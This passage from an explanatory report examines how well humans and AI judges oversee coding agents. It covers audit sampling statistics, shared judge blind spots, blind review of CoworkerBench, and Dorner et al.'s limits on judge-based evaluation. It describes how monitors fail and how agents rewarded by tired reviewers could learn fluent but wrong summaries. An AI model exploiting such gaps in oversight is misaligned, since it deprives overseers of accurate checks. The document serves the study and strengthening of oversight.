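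People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the repair itself probably took some of the extra time. A visible failure made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Most participants were intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code, and the seven advanced ones fixed 57% of the defects, so a professional team might do considerably better.

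Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Most such evidence comes from artificial tasks. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

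Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people often supervise agents badly, but blame the way companies design and use the agents. They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and requests for permission faster than anyone can assess them, and that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Over time, people also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that maintained those skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

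Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could compound. If developers train agents on people's approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent summary rewards the agent for writing fluent summaries. This is over-optimisation with a person as the judge. They present it as a risk, not an observed effect.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. Better explanations would help only partly, because people rarely study them closely and may trust an agent more just for giving one. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds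 of automation and from chatbots, so it is still uncertain how much skill people lose by supervising agents.

Monperrus and Mitchell's team both think routine human approval of agents' work, as companies now practise it, provides little protection. They differ on whether to abandon it or repair it. If Mitchell's team is right about skills, Monperrus's plan has a serious weakness, because it reserves people for the hardest cases but takes away the ordinary work that would prepare them. Regular audits could give reviewers some of that practice and are also a good way to measure the judge.

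### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, a person thoroughly checks pieces of work drawn at random from everything the judge has accepted. Suppose that a share q of the accepted work is wrong. The chance that 300 randomly chosen pieces contain no errors is

(1 − q)^300

At q = 1%, this is 4.9%. If the auditors find no errors, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. For a quick estimate of the limit after n audits without an error, divide 3 by n. If the auditors do find errors, the limit rises:

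| Errors found in 300 audits | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

A limit of 1% is too loose for some purposes. A company that accepts 10,000 changes a day could still let in almost 100 bad ones. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the auditors would have to check about 30,000 pieces without finding an error. Sampling therefore can't show that disasters are rare enough, so a company needs other protection against them, such as a quick way to undo a change.

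The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every error in the sample. If they caught only 39%, as participants did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, finding no errors in 300 pieces would put the limit at about 2.5%. Auditors with more time and better tools should do better, and a company can check this by planting known errors in the sample, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend for testing reviewers.

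A clean audit suggests that the accepted work is good, but it may reveal little about how well the judge works. If 99.9% of the generator's work is correct, a judge that accepts everything will pass this audit about three times in four. To measure the judge's true and false acceptance rates, auditors also need a random sample of the work it rejected. They should repeat the audit when the company changes either model, because the old result may no longer apply.

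### Why flagged cases are not enough

Cases where the judge is unsure or several judges disagree contain more errors, but a person who reviews only those cases will never see a mistake that every judge makes.

Suppose a panel of three judges accepts 1,000 pieces of work. The judges are unanimous on 950, of which 20 are wrong, and split on 50, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewing the 50 split cases is a good use of a person's time, because one in five contains an error. But if the company reviews only those cases, it will correct all ten errors in them and have no sign of the 20 in the unanimous cases. A random sample of 300 unanimous cases would contain about six of those errors.

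The 30 favourable verdicts on the premature offer to the advertiser show that real judges make this kind of shared mistake. AI peer reviewers also miss many of the same weaknesses in papers. Monperrus suggests training judges to say when they don't know and requiring several agents to agree before approving a change. Both measures would catch some errors, but not a mistake that all the agents make with confidence.

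A company can also send cases to people based on the stakes, as Meta and Anthropic do with risky code changes. For example, a rule that a person must approve any change to the login system works even if no judge has flagged a problem. People would then read the high-risk and uncertain cases, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Comparing the judge with blind reviewers

The people who check a judge should reach their own verdicts before they see the judge's, or they may simply agree with it. When Barres and colleagues checked the judge in CoworkerBench, human reviewers ruled on 953 checks without seeing the judge's answers. A reviewer agreed with the judge on 93.1% of checks and with a second reviewer on 90.4%. After the reviewers discussed their differences and reached a consensus, the judge matched it on 97.8%.

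On this measure, the judge was at least as reliable as an individual reviewer. But an agent passes a workday only if it passes every check, so errors on individual checks add up. The judge's overall verdict matched the reviewers' on 94.7% of 150 workdays, and in all eight disagreements it passed a day that the reviewers had failed. If the reviewers had failed half of the 150 days (an invented figure), the judge would have wrongly passed eight of 75, a false acceptance rate of about 11%.

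When the judge graded each workday three times, it gave the same verdict every time on 98.1% of them, so repeating the judgment would have done little to correct its leniency. The judge had a detailed written check for everything it ruled on, so the result doesn't carry over to judges that must decide for themselves what matters.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If a judge agrees with people this often, a company might hope to measure its generator mostly with the judge and need very few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. In the method they analyse, the judge marks a large set of answers and people mark a small random sample. The sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the company corrects for it. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

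estimated accuracy = average of the judge's marks + average of (human mark − judge's mark) in the sample

If the judge accepts 96% of the large set but is four percentage points too generous in the sample, the estimate is 92%.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited marks from the judge, n human labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

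labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's answers, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee even that. Suppose a generator gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. The three invented judges below all give the right verdict 95% of the time:

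| Judge | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | 300 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Catches half of the errors | 25 | 25 | 387 |
| Catches every error | 50 | 50 | 570 |

The last judge would be an excellent filter because everything it accepts is correct. The theorem limits only how much a judge helps to measure average quality, not how many errors it can remove.

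In tests on exam questions and chatbot replies, the possible saving from accept-or-reject verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. A judge can save more if judging is much easier than doing the work. If it makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit is a factor of four. But that advantage is harder to keep as generators improve. A judge that is right 98% of the time is limited to a factor of two once its generator is equally accurate.

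### Where people keep approval

Macedo studied 50 published "loops", reusable instructions that tell a coding agent when to start, how to check its work and when to stop. Of these, 36% include human approval, mostly before an action that destroys something, affects a live product, spends money or reaches people outside the company. Only one loop uses a person as its main check on the work. Half rely mainly on an exact test, such as whether a program runs without an error, and 22% rely mainly on a language model as judge. Macedo was the only person who classified the loops. They all come from one public catalogue, so they show what some developers recommend, not necessarily what most companies do.

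*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the policies of many open-source projects generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, take part themselves and remain accountable for the result.

In loops that include human approval, software usually does the routine checking, and a person mostly approves the steps that are hardest to undo. Someone who approves a payment or deleting a database may not have read the code behind it, but they have decided to take the risk and can answer for that decision, provided the approval really came from a person.
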